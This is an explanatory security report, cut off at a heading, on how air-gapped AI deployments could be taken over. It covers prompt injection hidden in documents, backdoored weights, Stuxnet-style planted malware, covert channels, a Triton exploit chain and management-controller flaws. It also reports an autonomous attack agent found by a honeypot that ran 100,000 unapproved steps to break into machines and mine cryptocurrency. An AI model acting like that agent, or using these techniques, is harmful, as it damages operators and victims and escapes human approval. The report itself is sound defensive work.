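# Remote takeover of isolated AI systems through network access or copied code

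## What is an isolated AI system, and what does it mean to take one over?

An isolated AI system is an AI model and its supporting software, run with connections to outside networks removed or tightly limited. Most people use AI models by sending requests over the internet to a provider's data centre. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories often cannot send their material to a provider, so they run the model where the data is held. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, argues for this mainly because a cloud provider can see all its clients' queries and because cloud models are open to prompt injection, in which a model treats text placed in the material it reads as instructions. Isolation deals well with the first problem but does much less about the second, because injected text arrives in documents that the system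 still has to take in.

The practice is recent. In May 2024 Microsoft put a model based on GPT-4 on a cloud cut off from the internet, for use by US intelligence agencies. Fortune (2024) reported that a senior Microsoft executive called it the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet. A better documented case is Venado, a supercomputer at the nuclear weapons laboratory in Los Alamos. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado, by then on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model for researchers at three national laboratories. OpenAI delivered the model by hand. A Vox article, quoted by Teun van der Weij in a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an OpenAI representative arriving in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases.

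More such systems are planned. Google Cloud (2025) announced a contract to supply a NATO training and analysis centre in Poland with a disconnected cloud that includes AI services. In May 2026 the US War Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. Neither announcement shows that a system is already in use.

### The parts of a deployed system

A deployed AI system is a fairly ordinary computer installation with one unusual component, the model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, treats the model as one part of a larger system, and an attacker may begin with any of the other parts.

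The unusual component of an AI system is its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. They are stored in large files and do nothing until a program called an inference server loads them. The inference server also receives requests and returns the model's answers. The arithmetic happens on accelerator chips, usually graphics processors, which hold a copy of the weights in their own memory while the model runs. The chips are installed in a host, the physical server with its operating system. Anyone who controls the operating system can generally read or replace whatever the inference server handles.

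Most server boards also carry a management controller, a small computer that lets administrators control the server remotely. It has its own processor and often its own network socket, and it keeps running when the server is switched off. An administrator, or an intruder who reaches the controller, can use it to restart the server or reinstall the operating system from another room.

The last components are the tools and data sources, which include the document stores the model searches, the databases it queries, and the programs it can start. These determine what a bad answer can affect. A bad answer from a model that only prints text can mislead the person reading it, but one from a model with command-line access can change the machine the model runs on.

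Weights are harder for defenders to check than the other parts of an AI system. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, distinguish artifacts whose behaviour a reader can work out from their contents, such as scripts and configuration files, from trained artifacts, whose behaviour nobody can infer by inspection alone. An engineer can read a suspicious script to find out what it does, but reading the several billion numbers in a weights file won't show what the model will do.

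### Degrees of isolation

The loosest form of isolation is a sandbox, software that limits what a program can reach on a machine that may itself be connected to a network. A flaw or wrong setting in that software can give the program access to the rest of the machine, including any network connection.

A private network isolates an AI system further because its machines have no direct internet access. The people who run them still need outside software, so they install a package proxy, an internal server with an internet connection that fetches and stores outside packages for the other machines. An outsider cannot reach the AI system directly, but can reach the proxy, which the system's machines contact and trust.

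Vendors sell different degrees of isolation. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* page lists a connected version, in which Google manages hardware in the customer's data centre, and an air-gapped version. Both keep the computing on the customer's premises, but only the air-gapped version has no link to Google.

An air-gapped system has no network connection to outside networks, so data enters and leaves only on physical media. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes how software is installed on such a system. The person installing it downloads the software on a connected machine, copies it to an external drive or thumb drive, and uploads it to the air-gapped system. They then compare the file's checksum, a short value computed from its contents, with the expected one. This detects whether someone altered the file on the way, but not whether anything went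 wrong before the vendor computed the checksum.

Some operators also restrict which way data can move. They can allow drives in but never out, or use a data diode, a device that physically lets data pass in only one direction. Strictly speaking, a diode ends the air gap because it creates a link. But the link can't carry replies, and for many attacks the lack of replies is the greater obstacle.

Everyday usage is looser than these definitions. Breaking Defense's *Joint Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025) describes an air-gapped cloud as one whose software and data sit on a government intranet with no connection to the global internet. In this sense, the gap surrounds a whole network, which may have many machines and users, and an outsider who gets onto any of those machines has already crossed it. The classified networks in the War Department's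 agreements are shared in this way. One of the two tiers involved is Impact Level 6, which Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes as the level for storing and processing information classified up to secret. Los Alamos calls Venado's network classified but does not call it air-gapped.

Isolating a system does not remove any compromise that occurred beforehand, so its earlier use matters. According to Vox, Venado was first used for general research, with o3 already installed, and moved to the secure network that August. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with it before the move.

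### Four kinds of takeover

Takeover here means that an outsider gains the power to decide what the system runs, computes or says, whether or not they break into it.

Control of the host is the familiar kind of takeover. The attacker runs programs of their choice on the server, which is called remote code execution when done over a network. From the host, they can read requests and answers, copy the model's weights, or replace the model.

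An attacker can alter the weights without changing the software, either by editing some of the numbers or by substituting a file with different ones. The inference server then loads the result as it would any model. This breaks the system's integrity, the property that code, data and weights have not been altered without authorisation. The change may show in every answer, or it may be a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Ordinary testing is likely to miss a backdoor.

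An attacker can control a model's behaviour through its inputs without changing any stored files. A sentence in a document steers the model while the document is in its context, and the effect usually ends with the request unless the system saves the text and reads it again later.

In unauthorised use, someone with no right to the model gets it to work for them, perhaps through a borrowed password or an unguarded terminal. The model works exactly as its builders intended, and its weights and software are unaltered, so an integrity check won't detect the misuse.

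Host control normally brings the other three with it, but they only sometimes lead to host control. Smith and Ingram point out that a malicious query to a model with terminal access can result in code execution. At that point, an attacker who was steering the model also controls the host.

Their survey also reports that attackers traditionally sought to gain access, escalate their privileges, move through the network and steal data. With AI systems, they can instead target the output by slowing the system, flooding it with false alarms or lowering its accuracy. This is a concern for isolated systems because an attacker can degrade the output without having a way to send data out. Smith and Ingram add that attacks on the software around a model are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model itself, provided the attacker already has access to the machines. Isolation is meant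 to prevent that access, so their ranking may not hold for air-gapped systems.

### Live control and planted control

Live control means that the attacker sends commands, sees what happens and sends more. This requires a two-way channel, which lets the attacker explore an unfamiliar network, recover from mistakes and change plans.

Planted control needs only one delivery. The attacker makes every decision in advance and builds it into something that will act alone, such as a package that behaves differently after a certain date or a weights file with a backdoor. Breaking Defense cites Stuxnet, the malware that the US and Israel are accused of smuggling into closed Iranian nuclear networks on thumb drives, as an example of an air gap that failed. The disadvantage of planting is that the attacker can't see inside the system. If they have guessed the wrong software version, what they planted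 may not work, and they may never find out.

An attacker needs some path outward, however slow, to steal weights or read secrets, but not to sabotage the system, bias its answers or suppress warnings. An air gap is therefore a much stronger defence against theft than against interference. The general claim that air-gapped systems are harder to crack tends to hide this difference.

### Three routes in

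An attack on an isolated system can use a network link that somebody left open, forgot about or needed, such as the package proxy, a management controller on the wrong network or a vendor's support connection. It can also be carried in on a drive or in a software update, a document or a replacement part. The remaining route is copied code, a phrase that has two different meanings.

One is the inherited flaw, which arises because developers usually copy code from other projects or depend on shared packages, so a mistake in the original spreads to the software that reuses it. Cesarano and Monperrus traced all the direct and indirect dependencies of 48 open-source projects that AI systems use in production, and found 11,508 packages containing about 392 million lines of code. That total covers data gathering and training as well as serving, so an organisation that only runs a finished model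 would need less of it. Even so, an attacker who finds a flaw in a popular package has found it in every system that includes the package, whether or not the system is isolated.

The other is the attacker's own copy. Anyone can download open-source software and the weights of many models, so an attacker who knows roughly what the target runs can build the same system and practise on it until the attack works. If the target's weights are secret, the attacker can use a stolen copy instead.

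A copy of the target's code lets an attacker look for flaws and rehearse exploits, but reaching the target still requires a network link or a person or device to carry the exploit in. The copy is most useful when the attacker plants code behind an air gap and can't see whether it is working. Testing the code beforehand on their own machine gives them feedback that the air gap will later block.

### An invented example: the customs system

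Suppose a customs agency uses an air-gapped system, with no cable or wireless link leaving the building, to read the paperwork for incoming cargo. The system has a few servers with accelerator chips in a locked room, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download), an open-source inference server and a searchable store of past declarations. Officers load invoices, packing lists and letters from importers. The model translates them, extracts the contents and flags some consignments for inspection. Similar products exist. TelecomTalk's *Airtel’s Air-Gapped Cloud Lets Organisations Run AI Without Internet Connectivity* reports that Airtel, an Indian telecoms company, offers text recognition, translation and information extraction on a version of Google's disconnected platform.

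A good deal still crosses the boundary of the customs system:

- A new version of the model arrives twice a year on a portable drive. With 100 billion weights at two bytes each it fills 200 gigabytes, and nobody at the agency can tell by reading the file what it will do.
- Software packages and security fixes come every month, downloaded on a connected machine in another office. The agency chose perhaps a dozen of these programs; the rest came along as dependencies.
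- Documents come in by the hundred every day. Strangers wrote them, and a few of those strangers are smugglers.
- Replacement hardware arrives when something breaks: drives, accelerator chips, whole server boards with a management controller and factory-installed software already on them.
- Staff go in and out, among them the agency's administrators, cleaners and the supplier's technicians. Commercial isolated clouds have the same dependence on people. Oracle describes one that the customer's or a partner's staff operate after training by the vendor, with the vendor's support on call for problems they cannot solve.
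- Some things leave as well, including the inspection list, printed reports, failed drives and the error logs that a technician takes away to diagnose a fault.

The agency can check some of these crossings much more thoroughly than others. It can compare a package with the publisher's checksum, and it can buy hardware from a supplier it knows. But it has no trusted original to compare with an importer's letter, because the importer is the author. These letters are the most frequent crossing and the one outsiders control most fully.

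Suppose a smuggler wants one container to pass without inspection. They could hide an instruction in an invoice, which would be control through inputs, or pay someone to tamper with the next model update so that a certain company name never raises a flag, which would be alteration of the weights. Neither method requires stealing the weights or seeing inside the locked room. In both cases the control is planted, but the smuggler is not entirely blind, because they can watch the port to see whether officers open the container. They learn one result per shipment, and lose the cargo when the attempt fails.

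## How have attackers reached air-gapped computers before?

The customs smuggler is invented, but real attackers have been getting software across air gaps since the mid-2000s. Their targets were industrial controllers, embassy computers and government networks, not AI systems. Usually somebody carried an infected drive or file inside, which could also happen with an isolated AI system.

### Stuxnet

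Stuxnet is malware that attacked industrial equipment in Iran, most likely at the Natanz uranium enrichment plant. The antivirus firm VirusBlokAda reported it in June 2010, after it had been spreading for at least a year. It targeted programmable logic controllers, which are small industrial computers that run motors and valves. Engineers write a controller's program on an ordinary Windows computer and then load it onto the controller. The security company Symantec noted in a February 2011 analysis that these Windows computers often have no connection to the internet or even to the internal network.

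Symantec suggested that a contractor or insider brought Stuxnet in, knowingly or not, perhaps on a removable drive, but it labelled the whole scenario speculation. Where the infections began is better established, because every copy of Stuxnet recorded the computers it had passed through. From these records, Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to ten original ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. At one of them, somebody plugged the same USB drive into three computers on one day.

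The attackers behind Stuxnet may never have needed to go near the plant. They could infect organisations close to it and rely on people who had business there to carry the malware inside. Within a local network, Stuxnet copied itself through flaws in Windows, one of which Microsoft had not yet fixed. It reached unconnected machines through removable drives, and it also hid in the project files that engineers exchange when they program Siemens controllers. Parts of it carried valid digital signatures because the attackers had obtained the signing credentials of two hardware companies. Spreading this freely made Stuxnet easier to discover. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 40 per cent of them outside Iran.

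Stuxnet did nothing on nearly all of those computers except spread. It looked for one model of Siemens controller, connected to at least 33 frequency converters (devices that set the speed of a motor) from either of two manufacturers, one Finnish and one based in Tehran. It then monitored the motors for about 13 days to check that they were running between 807 and 1,210 hertz. If they were, it raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes, then returned the equipment to normal. About 27 days later, it lowered the frequency to 2 hertz for 50 minutes. Stuxnet hid its changes, so an engineer who inspected the controller during this time would have seen the original program.

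An older version of Stuxnet, which McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues analysed in *Stuxnet 0.5*, had an even more exact description of its target. It was in circulation by November 2007 and attacked valves instead of motor speeds. It checked the labels engineers had given each device against a fixed pattern: modules numbered A21 to A28, each group of centrifuges arranged in 15 stages, and no more than 164 centrifuges to a group. The pattern matched what was publicly known of Natanz. Before closing the valves, the malware recorded normal sensor readings, which it replayed during the attack.

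#### Working without a live connection

Stuxnet could receive instructions. Copies on connected computers contacted the attackers' servers, which could send them new versions, and infected computers on the same local network passed updates to one another. But the main target computer probably had no outbound internet access, according to Symantec, so the attackers built every function needed for sabotage into the malware itself. The older variant worked similarly. According to McDonald and colleagues, its servers could supply new code but not direct individual actions, and a single updated copy arriving on a USB drive could update all the others on an isolated network.

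This was what the previous section called planted control, with an occasional chance to revise the planted code. The attackers did not need a reply from inside the facility. They may have had some feedback anyway, since international inspectors reported every quarter how many centrifuges at Natanz were running, and anyone who obtained those reports could track the facility's problems.

#### The damage

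The best-known damage estimate comes from the same inspection reports, which indicate that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, concluded that Stuxnet could have been the cause. Their strongest evidence is the frequencies at which Stuxnet ran the centrifuge motors. It raised them to 1,410 hertz, which is close to the speed at which the rotor of this type of centrifuge flies apart. After one of its attacks it reset them to 1,064 hertz, which a government official had told the institute in 2008 was the centrifuge's nominal frequency.

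The evidence that Stuxnet broke the centrifuges at Natanz is incomplete. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the frequency converters Stuxnet was looking for. They also considered a manufacturing fault, though they thought it did not explain why the machines took so long to fail. Iranian centrifuges already broke often, at a rate that officials close to the inspectors put as high as ten per cent a year. With 8,692 installed at the peak, that would be around 870 a year, and the plant lost roughly that many in a few months. That is a high rate, but not so far above normal that only sabotage could explain it.

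Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, acknowledged that a software attack had caused problems for a limited number of centrifuges. By February 2011 the same three analysts were more confident. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reported their view that the attack had had a significant effect and helped slow the nuclear programme, but had not stopped Iran from stockpiling enriched uranium.

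#### Rehearsal on replica equipment

Symantec reasoned that the attackers must have obtained the plant's design documents, because every controller is configured differently. It thought they must then have built a replica with the same controllers, modules and attached devices. It estimated that the whole effort took perhaps six months and five to ten core developers, plus testers and managers. Symantec inferred all this from the complexity of the code.

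Not everything in Stuxnet worked. The versions that Symantec analysed first contain a second sabotage routine, for a different controller model, that never runs because one function is missing. McDonald and colleagues found a complete attack on that model in the older variant. They could not tell whether the attack had succeeded, but they took the later change of method as a sign that it had not fully achieved its makers' goals.

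### ESET's review of 17 frameworks

Most known malware for air-gapped networks was built to steal information. The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 frameworks, or sets of malicious programs that work together, that were publicly known at the time to target such networks. All of them used USB drives to carry data across the gap, attacked Windows, and did some form of spying. ESET also found sabotage functions in at least one.

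In most of the frameworks, the attackers first infect a connected computer in the same organisation by ordinary means such as an email attachment. When somebody inserts a USB drive into that computer, malware copies malicious code onto the drive. The code then has to run on an isolated computer. Sometimes a flaw in Windows lets the code run as soon as the user looks at the drive's contents. Sometimes the user opens a doctored document or software installer. In a few cases an accomplice with physical access runs the code on purpose, so the attackers don't need to infect a connected computer.

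About half of the frameworks could only send data out. Their makers decided in advance which files to collect and could not change the instructions once the malware was inside. An attacker can therefore steal files without live control, provided the drive eventually returns to a computer the attacker can reach.

ESET's review defined air-gap malware as malware with a hidden offline channel between the isolated system and the attacker, either two-way or outward only. Malware that enters an isolated system, does damage and never reports back would not meet this definition. The finding that all 17 frameworks were for espionage is therefore partly a result of how ESET chose them, and shouldn't be read as evidence that sabotage across air gaps is rare.

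The other limit is that security companies discover malware largely through reports that their products send back from customers' computers, and isolated computers send none. Several frameworks ran for years before anyone exposed them. Three of the 17 are known only from leaked documents, because ESET could find no samples. An attack that didn't need a connected computer or have to carry anything back out would be even harder to find.

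### GoldenJackal

In October 2024 ESET described two more toolsets used by a spying group called GoldenJackal. One was used against a South Asian embassy in Belarus from August 2019, and the other against a government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024. Building even one such toolset takes considerable resources, and ESET thought it unusual for a single group to build two in five years. ESET could not link the group to a particular state.

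The embassy tools turned an employee's USB drive into a courier. The process begins when the employee plugs the drive into an infected computer that has internet access:

1. Malware on the connected computer copies itself to the drive, disguised as one of the folders already there.
2. The employee takes the drive to an isolated computer and opens what looks like the folder, which starts the malware. It writes a description of the isolated computer onto the drive.
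3. When the drive comes back, the connected computer sends this description to the attackers' server, and the server returns programs to run.
4. On the drive's next visit to the isolated computer, the malware already there runs those programs. The employee doesn't have to click on anything.

Files stolen from the isolated computer leave on the drive during a later trip. The attacker has live control, but each exchange takes as long as the employee takes to carry the drive back and forth. A rule letting drives enter but never leave would end this two-way exchange, though it would not prevent the first infection.

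ESET never found the component that copies the malware to the drive or the one that gathers files on the isolated computer, and it inferred how they behave partly from GoldenJackal's later tools. It also could not establish how the connected computers became infected. Kaspersky, another security company, had earlier reported that the group used doctored software and malicious documents to infect computers.

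### Covert channels

Much research covers ways to cross an air gap without a removable drive. These methods use covert channels, which carry data through physical effects not designed for communication, such as sound, light, radio emissions or heat. Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel has studied more of these channels than almost anyone, and surveyed the techniques and countermeasures in a 2018 conference talk.

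In each case, the method is much the same. Malware on the isolated computer varies something it controls, such as fan speed or processor load, in a pattern that encodes ones and zeros, and a nearby receiver measures the effect and decodes it. Three experiments that his group published between 2014 and 2016 give an idea of the range. The last column is a simple calculation of how long each would need to send a 256-bit encryption key.

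| Experiment | What carries the data | Distance | Data rate | Time to send a key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirHopper | Radio emissions from the display, picked up by a mobile phone | 1 to 7 metres | 13 to 60 bytes a second | Under 3 seconds |
| Fansmitter | Noise from the cooling fans, picked up by a phone | Up to 8 metres | Up to 900 bits an hour | About 17 minutes |
| BitWhisper | Heat, picked up by a neighbouring computer's temperature sensors | Up to 40 centimetres | 1 to 8 bits an hour | 32 hours to 11 days |

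All three can send data only after malicious software has reached the isolated computer by another route. Most covert channels also only carry data out of the computer. BitWhisper is an exception because it lets two computers exchange short commands by heating each other, but the attacker must already have infected both.

These rates are fast enough for passwords and keys but too slow for large files. Transmitting the customs agency's 200-gigabyte model would take more than a century at AirHopper's fastest rate.

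ESET's 2021 review found no publicly disclosed attack that used a covert channel of this kind, only alleged sightings with no published analysis to support them. ESET argued that defenders should deal with USB drives, the method attackers are known to use, before turning to theoretical ones. That seems right for most operators, though a covert channel would be even harder to notice than a drive. Attackers also have reason to prefer USB drives, because a drive can carry more data in one trip than a fan could transmit in years.

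### How far these cases apply to AI systems

Where investigators could work out how attackers got in, it was through removable media, and often through people or organisations with legitimate business at the target. The sabotage at Natanz could run on instructions planted in advance, with no further contact with the attackers. The spying operations all needed a way to get data back out, even when the attackers had fixed every instruction beforehand.

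The entry methods apply most directly to AI systems, because an infected drive or a doctored installer can reach an AI server as it could reach an embassy PC. The specific techniques may not work on AI servers, which usually run Linux, because all 17 frameworks attacked Windows. But the office computers staff use to download updates and prepare drives may well run Windows, and GoldenJackal needed only a computer like that to begin.

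The spying frameworks mostly collected documents, which fit easily on a drive that someone is already carrying. An AI model's weights might fill the drive if the file is large, or take so long to copy that the user notices. People's questions to the model and its answers are small files, so they would be as easy to steal as documents.

To carry out their sabotage, Stuxnet's makers needed private knowledge of one plant and, if Symantec is right, a laboratory full of matching hardware. Someone attacking an AI system built from public software and a downloadable model could rehearse on a copy for much less. However, the effect of altering a model's weights is much harder to foresee than the physical result of changing a motor's speed, as Stuxnet did. None of these attackers tried to alter a model or steer one with text, so experiments on models are needed to find out whether either would work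 across an air gap.

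## Which network links remain, and how are AI servers taken over through them?

Stuxnet and the embassy spying tools travelled on USB drives because their main targets had no outside network connection to attack. Many AI systems called isolated still have at least one. Some links cross the system's boundary, such as a package proxy's connection to the internet. Others run only between machines inside it, such as the cable that carries an officer's question to the customs agency's model. An outsider attacking over a network needs a link that crosses the boundary, but the internal links determine which other machines they can reach once inside.

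### The remaining links and how to close them

The request interface is the network address where an inference server accepts questions. Anyone who can reach it can at least use the model unless something checks their identity, and often nothing does. According to OpenVINO's *Security Considerations*, the OpenVINO model server requires no authorisation until the operator sets a key. NVIDIA designed its popular inference server, Triton, to run behind a gateway, a separate program that checks users' identities and passes on only permitted requests. The ready-made version of Triton has a full set of functions switched on, and NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* advises operators to expose only the ones they need.

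The most dangerous of these functions loads new models. Some models include code that the server runs, so anyone who can load a model may be able to run any program on the server. Triton has no sandbox to contain that code. By default, Triton loads models only at start-up, and NVIDIA recommends keeping this setting so that nobody can swap them while the server is running.

An attacker can also use the request interface to make the server open an outgoing connection. The monitoring company GreyNoise recorded people sending such requests to what looked like Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computers. They asked it to download a model from an address they controlled, then watched for the connection. A firewall that blocks outgoing connections stops this. This helps even on a private network, because the operator may not know every function that can open one.

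A large model may not fit on one server, so operators split it across several, which constantly exchange intermediate results. The software often skips encryption and identity checks on this traffic to save time. An attacker on the same network could read or alter the data, or exploit a flaw in the program that receives it. ShadowMQ, a flaw that spread to several inference servers through copied code, was in this kind of messaging. The network switches between the servers also run software that can have flaws. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) lists a high-severity flaw in NVIDIA's switch software that could let an attacker run code through the messages devices exchange about their links. The remedy is to put the servers that share the model on a separate network that office computers can't reach, and to update the switches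 regularly.

An attacker could influence what the AI servers install by taking over the package proxy through a flaw in its program, or by publishing a malicious package and waiting for the proxy to fetch it. The proxy can also leak data, because malware on an AI server could hide information in the names of the packages it requests. Operators can reduce both risks by limiting the proxy to an approved list of packages and preventing it from opening connections to the AI servers. The servers then contact the proxy only when an administrator wants an update.

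Monitoring connections are easier to overlook. Triton publishes measurements of its activity by default. NVIDIA recommends turning this off where nobody needs it and leaving request tracing off too, because either could expose sensitive information. If the measurements go to an outside monitoring company, an intruder can use that connection to send data out. If the monitoring software also accepts commands or updates from the company, someone who breaks into the company can send instructions in. Keeping the monitoring system inside the network boundary closes both routes.

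Licence checks raise a similar problem. Some commercial software regularly contacts its vendor to confirm that the customer has paid, so the operator adds a firewall exception to allow the connection. A licence file delivered by hand or a licence server inside the boundary removes the need for the exception.

Tool connections give an attacker the most access for the least effort. Many AI systems now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to find and call outside programs. The programs that offer these tools, called MCP servers, may read files, query databases or run commands. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing the AI Agent* that MCP servers are ordinary code with ordinary flaws, such as letting a user insert a system command into a request. Anyone who reaches an unprotected MCP server can call its tools directly, without going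 through the model. Operators should require a login, block access from outside networks and give each tool only the permissions it needs. For example, a tool that looks up past cargo declarations should not have permission to write files.

### How an attacker could take over Triton

In August 2025 the security company Wiz published a chain of three flaws that could let an attacker take control of an NVIDIA Triton server without logging in. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* traces the chain to Triton's Python backend, which runs models written in Python. Several other parts of Triton depend on this backend, so a server might use it even if its operator had chosen a different one.

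The Python backend consists of two programs that exchange data through shared memory, an area that both can read and write. Each area has a name, and a program that knows the name can ask to use it. Triton offers shared memory to its users too, so that a program on the same machine can leave a large input there instead of sending it over the network. The attack confuses the private area with the ones meant for users:

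1. The attacker sends an unusually large request. Triton can't process it and returns an error message, which by mistake includes the name of the backend's private area.
2. The attacker then asks Triton to treat that area as one of the user's own. Triton did not check whether the area was private, so the attacker can read and change the backend's internal data through what look like normal requests.
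3. By corrupting that data, the attacker could make the backend run code of their choice. Wiz described two ways of doing this in outline but withheld the details.

An attacker who controlled the server could steal its models, read users' data, alter the answers or move on to other machines. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) is more cautiously worded but supports the main point. It lists nine flaws in Triton, four of which might let an attacker run code. One of these four, in the Python backend, requires only a request. NKI's *CVE-2025-23319*, an entry in the Hungarian government's vulnerability list, rates this flaw's severity at 8.1 out of 10. The score reflects serious consequences and no need for a login, but also the difficulty of the attack.

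Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server SharedMemoryManager Error Message Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) describes what appears to be the same leak as the one in Wiz's chain. NVIDIA heard about it through a hacking contest 19 days after Wiz's report. The advisory adds that an attacker who combined the leak with other flaws could run code as root, the account with full control of the machine. NVIDIA supplies a restricted account for Triton, but the operator has to choose it when starting the server.

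Wiz reported no real attacks that used the chain. NVIDIA released the repaired version 81 days after Wiz reported the problem, and Wiz published an outline of the attack the same day. Operators with an internet connection could update at once. The customs agency, which brings in software once a month, might run the flawed version for several more weeks while anyone could read how the attack worked. Isolation delays the update, though it also makes the server harder to reach in the meantime.

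Operators could have stopped this attack by changing Triton's settings, even before the fix existed. Triton lets operators restrict groups of functions to users who hold a secret, and restricting the shared-memory functions should have blocked the attack at its second step. Shared memory is useful only to programs on the same machine, so an operator whose users all connect over the network would lose nothing by restricting those functions.

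### Why management controllers matter when the main network is cut

Disconnecting a server's main network cable does not disconnect its management controller, which often has its own network socket. Administrators who want to restart the server from their desks may connect that socket to the office network. An intruder on the office network then has a route to the AI server even though its main cable is disconnected.

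Attackers have already used at least one controller flaw, catalogued as CVE-2024-54085. It affects MegaRAC SPx, controller software made by American Megatrends (AMI). An attacker can skip the controller's login by making a request appear to come through an interface meant for its own server's operating system. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* gives the flaw the maximum severity of 10.0. The security company Eclypsium disclosed it in March 2025. On 25 June, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2025), added it to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* says it was the first controller flaw on the list.

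CISA lists a flaw only when it has evidence of real attacks, so this listing is stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration. The listing doesn't identify the victims or indicate that the attackers were after AI systems. According to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, federal agencies had until 16 July to apply the vendor's fix or other protections, or to stop using the product if none were available.

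For *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, NVIDIA's security researchers examined a widely used package of AMI firmware, the software built into the controllers. They found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for nine.

Several of these were old or basic mistakes. The controller took slightly longer to reject a username whose first letters were correct, so the team could work out valid names from the delay. A weakness known since 2013 then let them obtain a scrambled form of the password, which they could use to test guesses on their own computers. The firmware also stored encrypted passwords next to the keys that decrypted them. Another flaw let the team run code on the controller during a login attempt, before it had accepted any password. The controller lacked standard protections that make such flaws hard to exploit.

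The researchers then used the controller, which lets an administrator see the server's screen and use its keyboard remotely, to change how the server started up. This gave them a command line on its operating system without their needing any of its passwords. Secure Boot, which is meant to prevent a server from starting unapproved software, was off on this machine. The team confirmed that they could also turn it off themselves by writing directly to the chip that stores the start-up settings. The server's disk was unencrypted, so they could read its contents.

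On an AI server, an attacker who got this far could copy the weights from an unencrypted disk or replace the inference server with a modified one, without sending the model any requests. AMI has since fixed the flaws, but operators of isolated servers still have to bring in the new firmware and install it.

NVIDIA recommends a separate management network that nobody can reach from the internet. For an air-gapped system, that network and every computer on it must also be inside the gap. A small operator like the customs agency could leave the controllers' network sockets empty and have an administrator walk to the locked room. The operator would need to check the settings first, because some server boards let the controller share the main network socket. Even with the controller's socket empty, an intruder who already controls the server's operating system may be able to plant code in the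 controller, where it would survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system.

### Attacks on exposed AI servers

The best counts of attacks on AI servers come from honeypots, decoys that researchers leave open on the internet to record who contacts them. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes one that Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, found within three hours. Requests that tested what the decoy could do began an hour later. It received more than 113,000 requests in a month, but only 23 per cent were related to AI.

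GreyNoise recorded 91,403 sessions on decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Two internet addresses produced 80,469 of them, or 88 per cent, in eleven days starting on 28 December. The senders tried at least 73 models by name, with harmless messages such as "hi" or a question about the number of US states. GreyNoise concluded that a professional group was building a list of servers that would give it access to paid models. Didier Stevens, who found the same question about states in his own decoy's records, also thought the senders mainly wanted models to use and did not necessarily intend to break in (*How many states are there in the United States?*, 2026). GreyNoise also recorded the attempts to make servers open outgoing connections, and thought security researchers were probably behind them.

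Pillar Security, another security company, recorded 35,000 sessions on its decoys between December 2025 and January 2026. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a main operation in which one set of machines searched the internet for open AI servers and others tested the servers they found, usually two to eight hours later. A website sold access to models at a discount of 40 to 60 per cent. A separate campaign looked for MCP servers and made up 60 per cent of the traffic by late January. The researchers thought this group was preparing to move deeper into its victims' networks, but they observed only the search, not any break-ins.

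The GreyNoise and Pillar totals shouldn't be added together. One of GreyNoise's two busy addresses is in the address block that Pillar linked to the resale operation, so both companies may have counted the same people.

Symantec's decoy, which imitated an unprotected AI service, had logged more than 127,000 requests when the company published its findings in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that most were searches for models or attempts to use stolen keys or find exposed configuration files. One visitor was an automated attack program with no model of its own, which sent the decoy its full instructions for a model there to carry out. The instructions covered about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval, including breaking into other computers and installing software to mine cryptocurrency.

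The program would have used a stranger's model to plan attacks without necessarily controlling the stranger's server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* explains that the program's own tools did the scanning and break-ins, against separate victims. Symantec's decoy did not run any of those tools. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* points out that Symantec did not say how many victims the program had compromised.

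#### Theft of model use

Outside the honeypots, the documented harm is mostly unauthorised use of models through cloud accounts. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) summarises cases that Google and its incident-response company Mandiant investigated that year. In one case, an attacker used stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's programs, to make more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, leaving the victim owing nearly a million dollars. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a May 2026 case, investigated by CrowdStrike, in which an attacker with a stolen cloud key sent almost 200,000 requests in two minutes.

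These attackers needed a valid key or account, and could use the model without controlling the machine it ran on. The same theft is hard against an isolated system because a thief who resells access needs a fast two-way connection.

#### Attempts to control the host

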